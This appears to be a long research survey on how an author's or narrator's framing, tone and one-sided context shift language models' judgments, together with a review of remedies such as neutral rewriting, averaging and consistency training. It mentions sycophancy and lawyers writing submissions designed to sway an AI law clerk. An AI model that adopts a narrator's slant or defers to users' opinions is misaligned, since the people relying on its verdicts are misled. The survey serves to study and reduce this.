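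Together, these experiments suggest that AI reviewers can respond too much to an author's tone and too little to whether the claims follow from the results, but the experiments used different models and papers. A stronger test would give the same reviewer four versions of each paper: a sound one and a faulty one, each written in both confident and cautious language.

AI reviewers pick up some real differences in quality. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the original ICLR papers, it rates an accepted paper above a rejected one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. A reviewer can be right that often and still favor confident authors.

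### Human reviewers

Nobody appears to have given human reviewers the same confident and cautious papers, so it isn't clear whether people would do better. Macharla Vasu and colleagues summarise related studies, mostly on language proficiency. In a controlled experiment from 2020, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues found preliminary evidence that reviewers rated the same scientific content lower when it was written in non-native-like English, but they tested only abstracts. A 2014 study of the journal *Stroke* found lower acceptance rates for submissions from non-English-speaking countries, even after accounting for other factors, but it compared different papers, so it can't show that language was the cause.

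People may therefore be biased in a way that the six AI reviewers mostly were not. There is less evidence on other aspects of style. A simulated peer review from 2024 found a modest association between writing style and reviewers' recommendations. Kousha and Thelwall found that, in many fields, complex language and length were more closely associated with ChatGPT's evaluations of research than with experts'. The language itself may not be the cause, since Li and colleagues found almost no change when they made the same paper's language more complex.

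The closest comparison for confidence is the 2014 study of cancer abstracts, in which spin raised the experts' ratings of a treatment's benefit. Those ratings aren't directly comparable with scores for a paper's quality.

Human reviewers also disagree with one another. On the 504 original ICLR papers, one human reviewer's score differed from the average of the others by about a sixth of the scale, or roughly 1.5 points on a 1-to-10 scale. That is more than three times the effect of confidence on Claude's scores. However, disagreements between people partly cancel out when a conference averages several reviews. If the same model reviews every paper, its preference for confident authors doesn't cancel out, even when its scores are averaged over several runs.

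## Whether more text weakens or deepens the narrator's influence

An author's tone can change an AI reviewer's score even when the reviewer has the full paper to check. A longer document might weaken or strengthen that influence. Suppose Owen's two-page complaint comes with forty pages of emails. The emails contain facts that could correct his slant, such as the date Marta changed the data list. But if the complaint itself runs to forty pages, the model reads forty pages of Owen's account and may end up closer to his view than it would after two.

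Both files are long, but only the second adds text in the narrator's voice. Researchers have tested both kinds of addition, with different results. Length can also matter because some models handle the middle of a long input badly.

### Political books

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models 51 questions about whether they supported or opposed policies such as stricter gun control or a ban on TikTok. The models then read a long text, summarised the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document", and answered the questions again. Seven of the 14 texts leaned conservative, including Machiavelli's *The Prince* and *Mandate for Leadership*, a policy programme for a conservative US administration. The other seven leaned progressive, including Marx's *Capital* and a 2010 speech by Senator Bernie Sanders. The researchers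 cut the texts off at 80,000 words.

In a second condition, the models searched the web for material about each title and summarised it themselves. The researchers also gave the models practical tasks in which each possible action implied a political position. In one, the model worked at a border checkpoint and used software tools to approve or refuse an applicant who had no documents.

The table shows the share of answers and tool choices that changed.

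| Model | Answers, after reading | Answers, after research | Tool choices, after reading | Tool choices, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

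These percentages count changes in either direction, so they are closer to flip rates than to framing shifts. Some of the changes are probably chance, and Geng and colleagues did not report how often a model changes its answers when it reads nothing in between. The research condition gives a rough upper limit on chance changes. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so chance can explain very little of its change after reading. Grok changed 27.2% after reading, far more than the 10.8% it changed after research. DeepSeek's two figures are close, so reading the books may have made almost no difference.

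Geng and colleagues suggest that research had a smaller effect because the agent collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books, partly for copyright reasons. Web pages about a book may also include criticism of it, so the model probably read more than one point of view. Either explanation fits the idea that long exposure to a single voice matters, but the two conditions differ in too many ways to confirm that idea.

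The tool choices are harder to interpret. Gemini changed about a quarter of them both after reading and after research. After reading, the rate was between 23% and 33% for every text, whatever its politics, which looks more like instability than influence. Grok's tool choices did depend on the text. It changed 59% to 70% of them after four of the conservative texts and no more than 23% after any progressive one. The paper's results for individual texts don't always match its totals, so these figures need some caution. For Grok's tool choices after reading, the individual results average 32.5%, but the total is given as 23.3%. For GPT-5's answers, they average 10.4%, but the total is given as 13.5%.

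### Whether the answers moved towards the text

Geng and colleagues found that the models' answers shifted towards the politics of the text they had read. GPT-5 initially gave the conservative answer to 21.6% of the questions. That share rose by 7.2 percentage points after it read conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after it read progressive ones. About 15% of its answers changed after a conservative text, so very roughly 11% of all its answers moved towards the author's side and 4% moved away.

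Four of the models also rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The last two columns of this table show how far each model's ratings moved away from the side it first took, averaged over the seven texts in each group.

| Model | Answers changed, conservative texts | Answers changed, progressive texts | Rating change, conservative texts | Rating change, progressive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 34.2% | 20.2% | +37.4 | −0.2 |
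| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.5% | 9.3% | +13.6 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4% | 10.6% | +6.2 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | 5.6% | +6.1 | −0.5 |

The models started out leaning progressive, so the progressive texts mostly supported answers they had already given and left little room for change. The difference therefore doesn't show that conservative authors are more persuasive. Grok changed a fifth of its answers after the progressive texts, but its average rating hardly moved, so many of those changes may have been random.

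### What a book contains besides framing

The study's main limitation is that a book contains arguments and facts as well as its author's framing. A model that changes its answer after reading a good argument may be doing what a careful reader should do. The researchers did not isolate the framing, which would have required testing a neutral version of each book, with the same arguments and facts but a narrator who takes no side.

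The results for individual books suggest that facts are only part of the explanation. *The Conservative Mind*, a history of conservative thought first published in 1953, changed 41.2% of Claude's answers, while *Mandate for Leadership*, which covers current policy in detail, changed 25.5%. A book from 1953 contains little about TikTok or student debt, so Claude may have adopted a general outlook and applied it to the questions. The instructions could have encouraged this, since Claude had just summarized the book's "spirit" and may have answered as the author would.

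Geng and colleagues tried to find out whether specific information in the texts caused the shifts in the model's answers. For ten of the questions, they hid the 10 to 200 most relevant sentences in six of the texts. Grok changed 90.0% of its answers after reading the complete conservative texts, and still changed 83.3% to 90.0% with those sentences hidden. They conclude that the texts' broader framing causes the shifts.

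But a text of 80,000 words has thousands of sentences, and an author who cares about a subject usually returns to it, so hiding 200 sentences can leave much of the argument intact. When Grok read *only* the ten most relevant sentences, it still changed 76.7% of its answers. So those ten sentences had most of the effect of the complete text, which suggests that specific arguments matter a good deal.

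The most direct test of length used extracts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive texts. The four models tested generally changed more answers as the conservative extracts grew longer. With the progressive texts, any change usually appeared early, and longer extracts added little.

This is some evidence that a narrator's influence can deepen with more text, but it rests on four texts, which the researchers selected because they produced visible changes. A longer extract also covers more subjects, so it is more likely to contain an argument about any given question. A better test would lengthen the text by restating the same points, without adding arguments. Naphade's finding that several paraphrases of one source can be persuasive suggests that repetition might be enough to influence a model.

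### The effect of a few sentences

Even a short text can produce large shifts in a model's answers. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) gave four models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, each with one short argument for or against it. Answers moved by an average of about 0.5 to 1.4 points on a scale from −2 to 2, depending on the model and on how Kaur presented the argument. These averages ignore direction, but most of the movement was towards the argument. With a supporting argument in the same prompt, Mistral's average answer rose from −0.28 to 0.79, more than a quarter of the scale. Some answers barely moved, including those to the statement that "our race has many superior qualities".

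In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) gave models lists of three to seven one-sentence arguments, all on the same side. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 10% of 30 disputed questions without the arguments and to 43% with them. Longer lists were not clearly more persuasive, but each question had its own list, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of the subject. Llama's increase disappeared when the arguments were about a different question, so the model was responding to their content and not just to the presence of one-sided text.

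*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) also found that influence did not grow with length. Twelve models judged code, comments or meals after a conversation containing 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts moved the next one by about five percentage points on average, and 5 had the same effect as 50. They were presented as the model's own verdicts, not as a narrator's account, so the result is only indirect evidence about narrators. It does show that an influence can reach its full strength early.

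*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested five open models on 15 decisions about fictional people and organisations, such as whether someone should buy a home or rent. Before each decision, the model read a Reddit passage of 40 to 150 words that gave personal opinions but no facts about the case. In one, the writer loved renting because somebody else dealt with the repairs. Unlike the book study, this one also had the models read neutral passages on the same topic for comparison, such as an explanation of the difference between an apartment and a condominium.

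| Opinion in the passage | Increase in the probability of that choice, compared with a neutral passage on the topic |
|---|---|
| Buying a home | 23 points |
| Renting | 32 |
| Wind power | 13 |
| Nuclear power | 27 |
| Remote work | 12 (could be chance) |
| Office work | 16 (could be chance) |

The prompt introduced each passage as an "external document", so the narrator was clearly not the user. This is therefore better evidence about narrators than the experiments with "Me" or "I believe". Still, these are matters of preference with no correct answer, and the passages gave their writers' reasons as well as their feelings.

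Zheng and colleagues tested newer models on 24 workplace decisions. In one, an arts centre had to choose between trying a new way of folding greeting cards on ten sets first and using it on all eighty at once. In some runs, the model first read a report about other businesses, where new procedures had either failed after a promising start or kept working. Without a report, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the less cautious option 41% of the time. That rate fell by 40 percentage points after a report of failures and rose by 42 after a report of successes. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell by 50 points after a report of failures and rose by 17 after a report of successes.

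A careful reader might learn from such a report how new procedures tend to turn out. But the models almost never chose the less cautious option, which is an extreme response to a report about unrelated industries, particularly one that warned readers not to treat it as a recommendation. The researchers had turned off reasoning in these models. Turning it on in Qwen3-32B did not help, and the effect of the positive reports grew by 24 points.

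### Facts that settle the answer

If facts correct framing, the narrator should have little influence when the prompt contains everything needed for the right answer. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked the five open models for the cheaper of two products that met a list of requirements, and gave them the price and specifications of both. They also gave the models reviews of features that didn't matter for the choice, such as packaging.

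Favourable reviews of the wrong product raised the models' probability of choosing it by 19 points, and unfavourable reviews raised it by 17. Given the facts, the reviews added no information about which product was right, so both shifts were mistakes. The tone of the reviews made little difference, which suggests that the models were more likely to choose whichever product the extra text discussed. In a long document, the amount of space a narrator gives to one side could therefore affect a model's conclusion separately from how favourably the narrator describes that side.

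### Headlines with and without the article

News headlines allow a closer test of whether facts correct a slant, because the same article can be paired with different headlines. Zhou and Zhang (2026) first graded 63,926 Chinese headlines in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, using a five-level scale from objective description to several kinds of manipulation at once. The two highest levels accounted for 6.8% of headlines from Xinhua, the state news agency, and 17.2% from Jingchu Net, a regional site. Health news had the largest share, at 25.2%.

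This survey shows how common slanted headlines are. For the experiment, Zhou and Zhang prepared a much smaller set, with five headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented. Models from four Chinese developers then rated each event's severity on a five-point scale, with and without the article. The table shows how far emotional and positive headlines moved the ratings compared with an objective headline, and how much of that bias disappeared when the model also had the article.

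| Model | Emotional headline alone | Positive headline alone | Reduction with the article | Shift left with the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% | about 0.16 |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% | about 0.18 |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% | about 0.26 |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% | about 0.35 |

The last column assumes that the reduction applies to the shift from emotional headlines.

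A model that defers sensibly should rely much less on the headline once it has the article. These models did, but the headline still shifted their conclusions, which is harder to defend.

The emotional headlines also used approximate numbers, so they differed slightly in information as well as tone. The article may have corrected the numbers but left some of the tone's effect. It may also have reduced the headline's influence by making it a smaller part of the input. Comparing it with an unrelated article of the same length would show how much of the reduction came from the facts.

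The models rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the objective ones, but they also rated the events as more severe. Models in the cancer-trial study could likewise detect spin and were still influenced by it. In 29 pairs of headlines that news outlets had published, the manipulative version raised severity ratings by 0.19 to 0.54 points. The emotional headlines in the main experiment raised them more, so the main figures may overstate the effect of everyday headlines.

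### Gain and loss wording with extra information

Extra information was less reliable in an experiment that worded each scenario once as gains and once as losses. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used choices modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The safe option always saved a third of the people, money, equipment or forest at risk, while the risky option saved either everything or nothing.

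Before choosing, a model could open some of seven information cards, on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case. The limit was two, three or four cards, and in another condition the model had no cards. The table gives the framing shift in percentage points. A positive number means the model chose the safe option more often when the outcomes were worded as gains.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
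|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

A shift counted as small enough to ignore if its whole margin of error was within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met this standard. Ten still showed a shift of at least 10 points that chance couldn't explain. The other six were inconclusive.

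The large drop between no cards and two cards probably exaggerates the benefit of information. The prompt also changed from a single question to a conversation in which the model first picked its cards, and most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. With cards, the models already chose the safe option 96% to 100% of the time under gain wording, so further reasons for it could only affect the loss version. That would shrink the shift even if the models remained just as sensitive to wording.

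The prompt is the same with two cards and with four, so comparing them avoids the change of prompt. Going from two cards to four reduced the shift by 7 to 13 points in four models, but increased it by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the remaining shift came from one scenario about a disease, in which the safe option meant that "400 people will die for certain". Leaving out the disease topic reduced their shifts to between 0 and 3 points whenever they had cards. Those models may have recognised a famous textbook problem, or responded to the explicit mention of deaths.

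Chandramouli and Gernand did not test models that reason before answering. They cite Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that such models were largely unaffected by gain and loss wording.

The experiment tests wording, so it is only indirect evidence about narrators. Its scenarios have no storyteller with a stake in the outcome who assigns blame or decides which facts to stress. The cards were also the same in both versions, and some described the outcomes as both gains and losses. They were more like the emails attached to Owen's complaint than extra pages of the complaint itself, where he could slant each new fact as he introduced it.

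## Whether instructions, neutral rewriting or training remove the effect

Extra evidence often weakens a narrator's influence without removing it, so researchers have also tried changing the instructions, the document and the model, with mixed results so far. Asking models to detect spin before rating a treatment reduced the average effect of framing on their ratings by about two thirds, but a stricter review prompt did not consistently make AI reviewers less sensitive to an author's emphasis.

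A good remedy makes the verdict depend less on the narrator while still letting it change with the evidence. A model that always blamed Owen and Marta equally would show no framing shift, but it would be useless to the personnel officer because it would ignore the evidence.

### Instructions to be balanced

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to be impartial. This relies on the model being able to recognise a slant and correct for it on request. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them in criminal cases. For each criminal case, the models wrote one summary with no role and one each as a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The prompts told the judge to be impartial, the prosecutor to consider both incriminating and exculpatory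 facts, and the defence lawyer to provide arguments that supported the client.

Two other models then checked which points from the decision each summary included. The table gives the percentage of points favourable to the defence that the summaries included, minus the percentage of unfavourable points they included. Each cell has one figure from each checking model.

| Role | Facts | Court's reasoning |
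|---|---|---|
| None | +4.7, +4.8 | −4.4, −6.1 |
| Judge | +2.6, +3.0 | −7.1, −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1, +1.9 | −9.3, −10.5 |
| Defence lawyer | +1.2, +4.1 | −2.5, −3.6 |
| Expert summary from a Swiss law blog | +1.2, +4.1 | −3.7, −6.2 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that summaries favour the assigned role even when the prompt calls for balance. The figures for reasoning support this, since the prosecutor's summaries leaned about 7 points further against the defence than the defence lawyer's did. The figures for facts don't, because the prosecutor's summaries had the most even selection and those with no role favoured the defence most. The prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases, so a good summary might include more of the reasoning that went against the defence, and an even balance isn't necessarily the right target.

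Human readers saw a much larger difference. Three annotators with Swiss legal training, who read only five criminal cases, judged all of o1's defence-lawyer summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. The two kinds of summary included similar facts, so much of the slant was probably in the wording and emphasis.

The researchers did not test the prosecutor's prompt without the sentence asking for balance, so the effect of that sentence is unknown. The slant also came from a role assigned in the user's request. An instruction might work better against a narrator's slant if nobody has told the model to take the narrator's side.

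### Eighteen methods, fifteen of them tested on summaries

The earlier draft by Alessa and colleagues compares 18 remedies for biased output. Three concern invented answers about the news, and the researchers tested the other 15 on summaries of 1,000 interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Five of the 15 were prompts, one of which told the model it was "an unbiased summarizer". Others summarised each part of the text separately, reordered the text, or adjusted the probabilities of certain words as the model wrote. The table shows how often a summary's sentiment differed from its source's.

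| Model and texts | No remedy | Best remedy | Worst remedy | Remedies that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | 14.9% | 18.9% | 26.6% | 0 of 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | 22.1% | 20.9% | 31.2% | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B, reviews | 14.5% | 13.6% | 21.2% | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B, interviews | 21.9% | 21.0% | 31.3% | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini, reviews | 34.5% | 22.5% | 33.2% | 15 |
| Phi-3-mini, interviews | 26.2% | 24.9% | 34.3% | 5 |

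The remedies clearly helped only Phi-3-mini on reviews, where it started with the highest rate. Most of them made the two Llama models worse. For Llama-3.2-3B on reviews, all five prompts gave rates between 23.0% and 24.0%, so the increase may come from something the prompts share rather than from their advice about bias.

Llama-3-8B's best result on reviews came from making negative words less likely. The 0.9-point improvement is within the margin of error, and the best of 15 results will usually look good partly by luck. This method could also introduce a new slant, because an accurate summary of a complaint needs negative words.

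Some remedies also made more summaries favor the start of the text. The researchers measured the share of summaries that were noticeably closer in meaning to the first third of the text than to the middle. For Llama-3-8B on reviews, making negative words less likely raised this share from 7.0% to 18.4%, and the "unbiased summarizer" prompt raised it to 22.9%, even though that prompt included a warning not to omit the middle.

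All these methods aim to preserve the source's sentiment, which is right for a summary of what Owen says but doesn't help when the officer asks who was at fault.

### Legal doctrine and the AI law clerk

Judges must promise to be impartial and must also justify their decisions through legal doctrine, the established set of questions and principles for a type of case. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested whether a duty to justify decisions this way would improve an AI law clerk, a model that drafts decisions for a judge. One of their concerns is that lawyers will write submissions designed to influence the model.

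The researchers had six models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, predict how the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 13 cases on freedom of assembly. They gave the models increasing amounts of legal material. Legal doctrine divides such a case into four stages: whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified, and what should follow.

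| What the models received | Correct rulings |
|---|---|
| A summary of the case | 72.9% |
| Summary and an outline of the doctrine | 74.9% |
| Summary and relevant passages from the Court's guide | 80.2% |
| Summary and a structured map of legal questions and precedents | 87.2% |
| Summary, passages and map | 90.1% |
| Summary, with passages and map merged into a plan of analysis | 95.6% |

Telling the models to follow the doctrine made no significant difference. Giving them detailed legal material improved their accuracy, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 13 cases. The 22.7-point gain in the last row has an error range of about 10 to 35 points. The weaker models also had help from a stronger one, because GPT-5 wrote the plans of analysis. But giving GPT-5 the passages alone lowered its own accuracy at high reasoning effort from 85% to 54%.

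Engel and colleagues present doctrine as a promising safeguard against bias and manipulation, but their experiment doesn't test manipulation. Every model read a case summary prepared by the Court's own registry, so no party could slant it. A direct test would give the clerk the protester's account in one run and the government's in another, and measure how much the framing shifts the conclusion with and without doctrine.

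A fixed list of questions could plausibly give some protection, because it directs attention to points that a narrator might prefer to avoid. Before the model judges Marta, the personnel officer could require it to answer how much extra work the new data list created, whether Owen asked for more time, and what the delay cost the client.

### Neutral rewriting, step by step

Neutral rewriting changes the document before the model judges it. The procedure has four steps:

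1. Extract each claim, along with the passage it comes from and the person who makes it.
2. Restate the claims without evaluative wording, and attribute any interpretation to the person who holds it.
3. Ask for a verdict on the restated version in a new conversation, so that the model hasn't seen the original.
4. Compare this verdict with the verdict on the original. If they differ, check whether the rewriting removed slant or evidence.

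Here is how the first two steps could work on Owen's paragraph:

| Owen's wording | Neutral restatement |
|---|---|
| "Two days before the Friday deadline, Marta rewrote the data list." | The report was due on Friday. On Wednesday, Marta changed the list of data it had to cover. |
| "I still finished the full report by Monday." | Owen delivered the report on Monday. He says that it was complete. |
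| "She responded by cutting me out of my own client calls." | Marta then took over Owen's calls with the client. Owen says that she did this in response to what happened with the report. |

The procedure depends on separating evidence from slant, which isn't always possible. "Full" sounds like boasting, but if Owen covered everything on the new list, it is a fact in his favour. "Responded" implies that Marta was at fault, but it is also testimony about her motive from someone who was there. A careless rewriter would delete both words and leave the model with less evidence than Owen provided. Keeping the words but attributing them to Owen preserves that evidence.

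Some slant can also survive rewriting. The restatement still omits that the client had nothing until Monday, which a rewriter can't add without Marta's reply or the emails. Rewriting could also introduce its own slant, as in "Owen missed the deadline", which is accurate but adopts Marta's emphasis.

The officer can check the rewriter by running both accounts through it. If the model still reaches different verdicts on the two neutral versions, some slant has probably survived. Matching verdicts are less conclusive, because a rewriter that deleted every disputed claim would also produce them. As a control, the officer can alter a relevant fact, such as moving Marta's change to the data list from Wednesday to the previous month, and see whether the verdict changes.

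In 2023, Weston and Sukhbaatar introduced System 2 Attention, in which a model rewrites its prompt to leave out irrelevant or opinionated text and then answers from the new version. A year earlier, Lee and colleagues had trained a model to combine left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event into one neutral summary. Combining several accounts has an advantage over rewriting a single one, since one article may contain what another leaves out.

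### Evidence on neutral rewriting

The closest direct test is *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, which measured whether the wording of probabilities changed seven models' advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims. One version of a decision might give a 60% chance of a good outcome and the other a 40% chance of not achieving it. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and their answer changed between versions in 32.4% of cases. In a test with repeated runs, putting the probability into one standard form reduced the rate from 34.2% to 6.7%.

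This is a large improvement, but the task was unusually easy. The two versions differed only in how they expressed one number, so standardising the format makes them almost identical. But Owen's and Marta's accounts differ in emphasis, order and implied motives, and no formula converts one into the other.

Rewriting also introduces errors. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset in which a model restated 191,817 claims in five styles, including authoritative and emotional ones. A second check, also by a model, rejected restatements that changed the main assertion, including 2.8% of the authoritative versions and 19.2% of those that appealed to consensus. These rewrites added framing, and removing it may be easier or harder. At an error rate of 2.8%, a document with 20 claims would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one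 altered claim, if errors are independent (1 − 0.972²⁰).

Anyone who tests a rewriter should therefore measure separately how well it removes slant and how well it preserves facts. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) does this for single sentences that violate Wikipedia's neutrality policy. A judging model decides whether the rewrite fixes the specific problem, then separately scores how well it preserves the content. Any rewrite more than 98% identical to the original, counted by characters, fails automatically. This stops a rewriter from scoring well by doing nothing, but it could also reject a good one-word correction to a long sentence. Checking one sentence at a time won't reveal facts that the whole document omits.

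### Third-person rewriting

A simpler approach is to change "I" to "he" or "she", which assumes that the model favours the speaker. In the exam-question experiment by Wang and colleagues, models followed a wrong opinion less often when it was attributed to "they" instead of "I". *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites similar results from controlled experiments, in which sycophancy was also lower when the user asked a question instead of making a statement.

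Rewriting an account in the third person probably reduces sycophancy more than it reduces the effect of narrator framing. Owen's last sentence becomes "She responded by cutting him out of his own client calls", which is just as critical of Marta. In Isley and colleagues' test, newer models showed no overall lean towards first-person narrators, so there may be little bias left for the rewrite to correct.

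Rewriting text in the third person can also change the model's task. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) used models to simulate people answering surveys. Models tend to choose answers that make the respondent look good, and rewording the questions in the third person reduced this bias on most items. The paper suggests three possible reasons: the model may respond less as if it were being evaluated, there may be no user opinion for it to agree with, or it may switch from playing a person to predicting what people would say. The results don't favour any of them. If the last one is right, a model that reads a third-person dispute might predict how most people would judge it instead of weighing the evidence.

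### Considering the opposite wording

In *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026), the model first answers a question, then rewrites the question with the opposite framing. For example, "men are more rational than women" becomes "women are more emotional than men". The model uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently, then revises its first answer. This takes four model calls per question.

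The main test used questions about social stereotypes that couldn't be answered from the text provided. The researchers measured bias separately for positively and negatively worded questions and took the difference. On average, DeFrame reduced this difference by 92% across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Simpler instructions to avoid bias often lowered overall bias but left a difference between the two wordings.

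The correct answer to all of these questions was "unknown", so a method that only made models more cautious would also have scored well. The same caution would be a mistake in a dispute that the documents settle.

It is also unclear how much the opposite wording contributes. The researchers added the steps one at a time for Llama-3.1-8B. For questions about race, asking the model to revise its answer reduced the gap from 6.0 points to 1.0, and the full method reduced it to 0.8. For disability, revision alone reduced the gap from 12.3 to 2.1, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. For gender, the full method reduced the gap from 3.9 to 2.5. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model a second attempt.

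For a complaint, the equivalent would be to have the model retell events from Marta's side before giving a verdict. Something similar worked for the students who read one side of a legal dispute. They were much less biased after rating the strength of the other side's case. But if the file contains only Owen's account, the model has to imagine Marta's and might invent facts in her defence.

### Averaging over orders and judges

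If the order of the documents affects the verdict, the officer can run the model once with Owen's complaint first and once with Marta's reply first, then average the results. Two documents need only two runs, but five can appear in 120 orders, so the officer would have to sample some of them.

*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) examines models that score many documents in one prompt and keep those above a threshold. Five specially trained models ranked documents almost equally well, but when the order of the documents in the prompt changed, the sets they kept overlapped by only 66% to 84%. The researchers describe averaging over several orders as the established remedy, which takes more computation with each order added.

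Averaging over orders won't help if the way Owen tells the story biases the model toward his account. Averaging over several judging models likewise doesn't cancel a bias that the judges share. In one test in *VoirDire* (2026), a model rewrote answers to include references, which can make them seem more authoritative. The average score from a group of AI judges moved by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale. Calibrating the judges before combining their scores reduced this shift to 0.23. The rewrites sometimes added information too, so part of the remaining shift may be justified.

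### Labelling findings, interpretations and inferences

A prompt can also require the model to label every statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or the model's own inference. This should make it easier to spot where the model has adopted the narrator's viewpoint. In a summary of Owen's complaint, "Marta took over the calls" would be a finding and "Marta punished him" an interpretation.

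In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) included this requirement in a prompt asking three current AI tools to write a review based on 102 articles about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Two experts rated the reviews without knowing which tool had written each one. Both found the labels unclear, and the prompt had not defined the label for inferences across articles.

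The labels also didn't stop the tools from overstating agreement. The prompt prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, but one review reported "absolute consensus", and all three described areas of agreement too confidently. One also repeated a mistake from several of the articles, describing the plume as moist when it is dry in the original definition. Correctly labelling that statement as an author's interpretation doesn't warn the reader that it is wrong.

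Al Kalbani and colleagues did not run the prompt without labels, so the labels may still have helped. The tools did better on a related task, filling in a database with a supporting quotation for each article. Two of them quoted accurately every time, and a script could check the quotations. This is encouraging for the first step of neutral rewriting, which also links each claim to a passage. But the tools were much worse at judging what the passages meant, and classified 40% to 79% of passing mentions of the plume as substantial discussions.

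### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning lets a model compare the narrator's interpretation with the facts before it reaches a conclusion. Chandramouli and Gernand cite Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that gain and loss wording had little effect on reasoning models in risky choices. But in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a third of their recommendations.

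The two results may be compatible. Of the changes in that study, 98% were to or from "uncertain", and the seven models together switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording. A test that offers only two options can't detect such a shift. The shift can still matter, because a complaint the model calls unclear may get a human review, while one it rejects may not.

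Turning on reasoning also gave mixed results in other experiments, so it is not a dependable remedy. It nearly eliminated position effects in two DeepSeek models but made Qwen3-32B more responsive to reports about unrelated businesses.

### Training for verdicts that don't depend on the narrator

Instructions and neutral rewriting leave the model unchanged, so users have to apply them every time. Training could make the correction permanent. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) trained Google's PaLM models on artificial examples, after which the models repeated their users' opinions less often. The method worked best when the researchers removed examples containing claims the model couldn't judge for itself.

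A more ambitious proposal is to train a model to reach the same verdict whoever tells the story. It appears to be untested on narrated disputes, but Frohmann and colleagues did something similar for document order. They showed a model the same documents in two random orders and trained it to minimise

(score − target score)² + *λ* × (variance of the scores across orders)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises scores that depend on order. The number *λ* sets how much consistency matters. Without the first term, the model could give every document the same score and be perfectly consistent. After training, a single run was more stable than the average of ten runs of an untrained model. But when another model answered questions using the top-ranked documents, 12.5% of its answers still changed with the order, compared with 14.9% to 16.4% for three other training methods.

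To apply this to narrators, developers would replace the two orders with two accounts. If *v*ₒ is the blame the model assigns to Marta after reading Owen's account and *v*ₘ the blame it assigns after reading hers, the second term becomes

*λ*(*v*ₒ − *v*ₘ)² / 4

This training works only if the two accounts contain the same evidence. A narrator's account can contain information about the case, whereas the order of documents usually doesn't. If developers trained a model on ordinary complaints and replies, which contain different facts, the penalty would teach it to ignore some of those facts. The accuracy term also needs a correct answer to train toward, and there is no agreed answer to how much blame Marta deserves. Developers could start with questions the documents answer, such as who changed the data list, and then test whether the training carries over to questions of blame.

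### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Remaining shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be unbiased | Alessa and colleagues: three small or older models | One sentence | Almost unchanged for interviews, sometimes larger for reviews |
| Legal doctrine | Engel and colleagues: 13 cases, neutral summaries | A legal database and extra model calls | Not measured |
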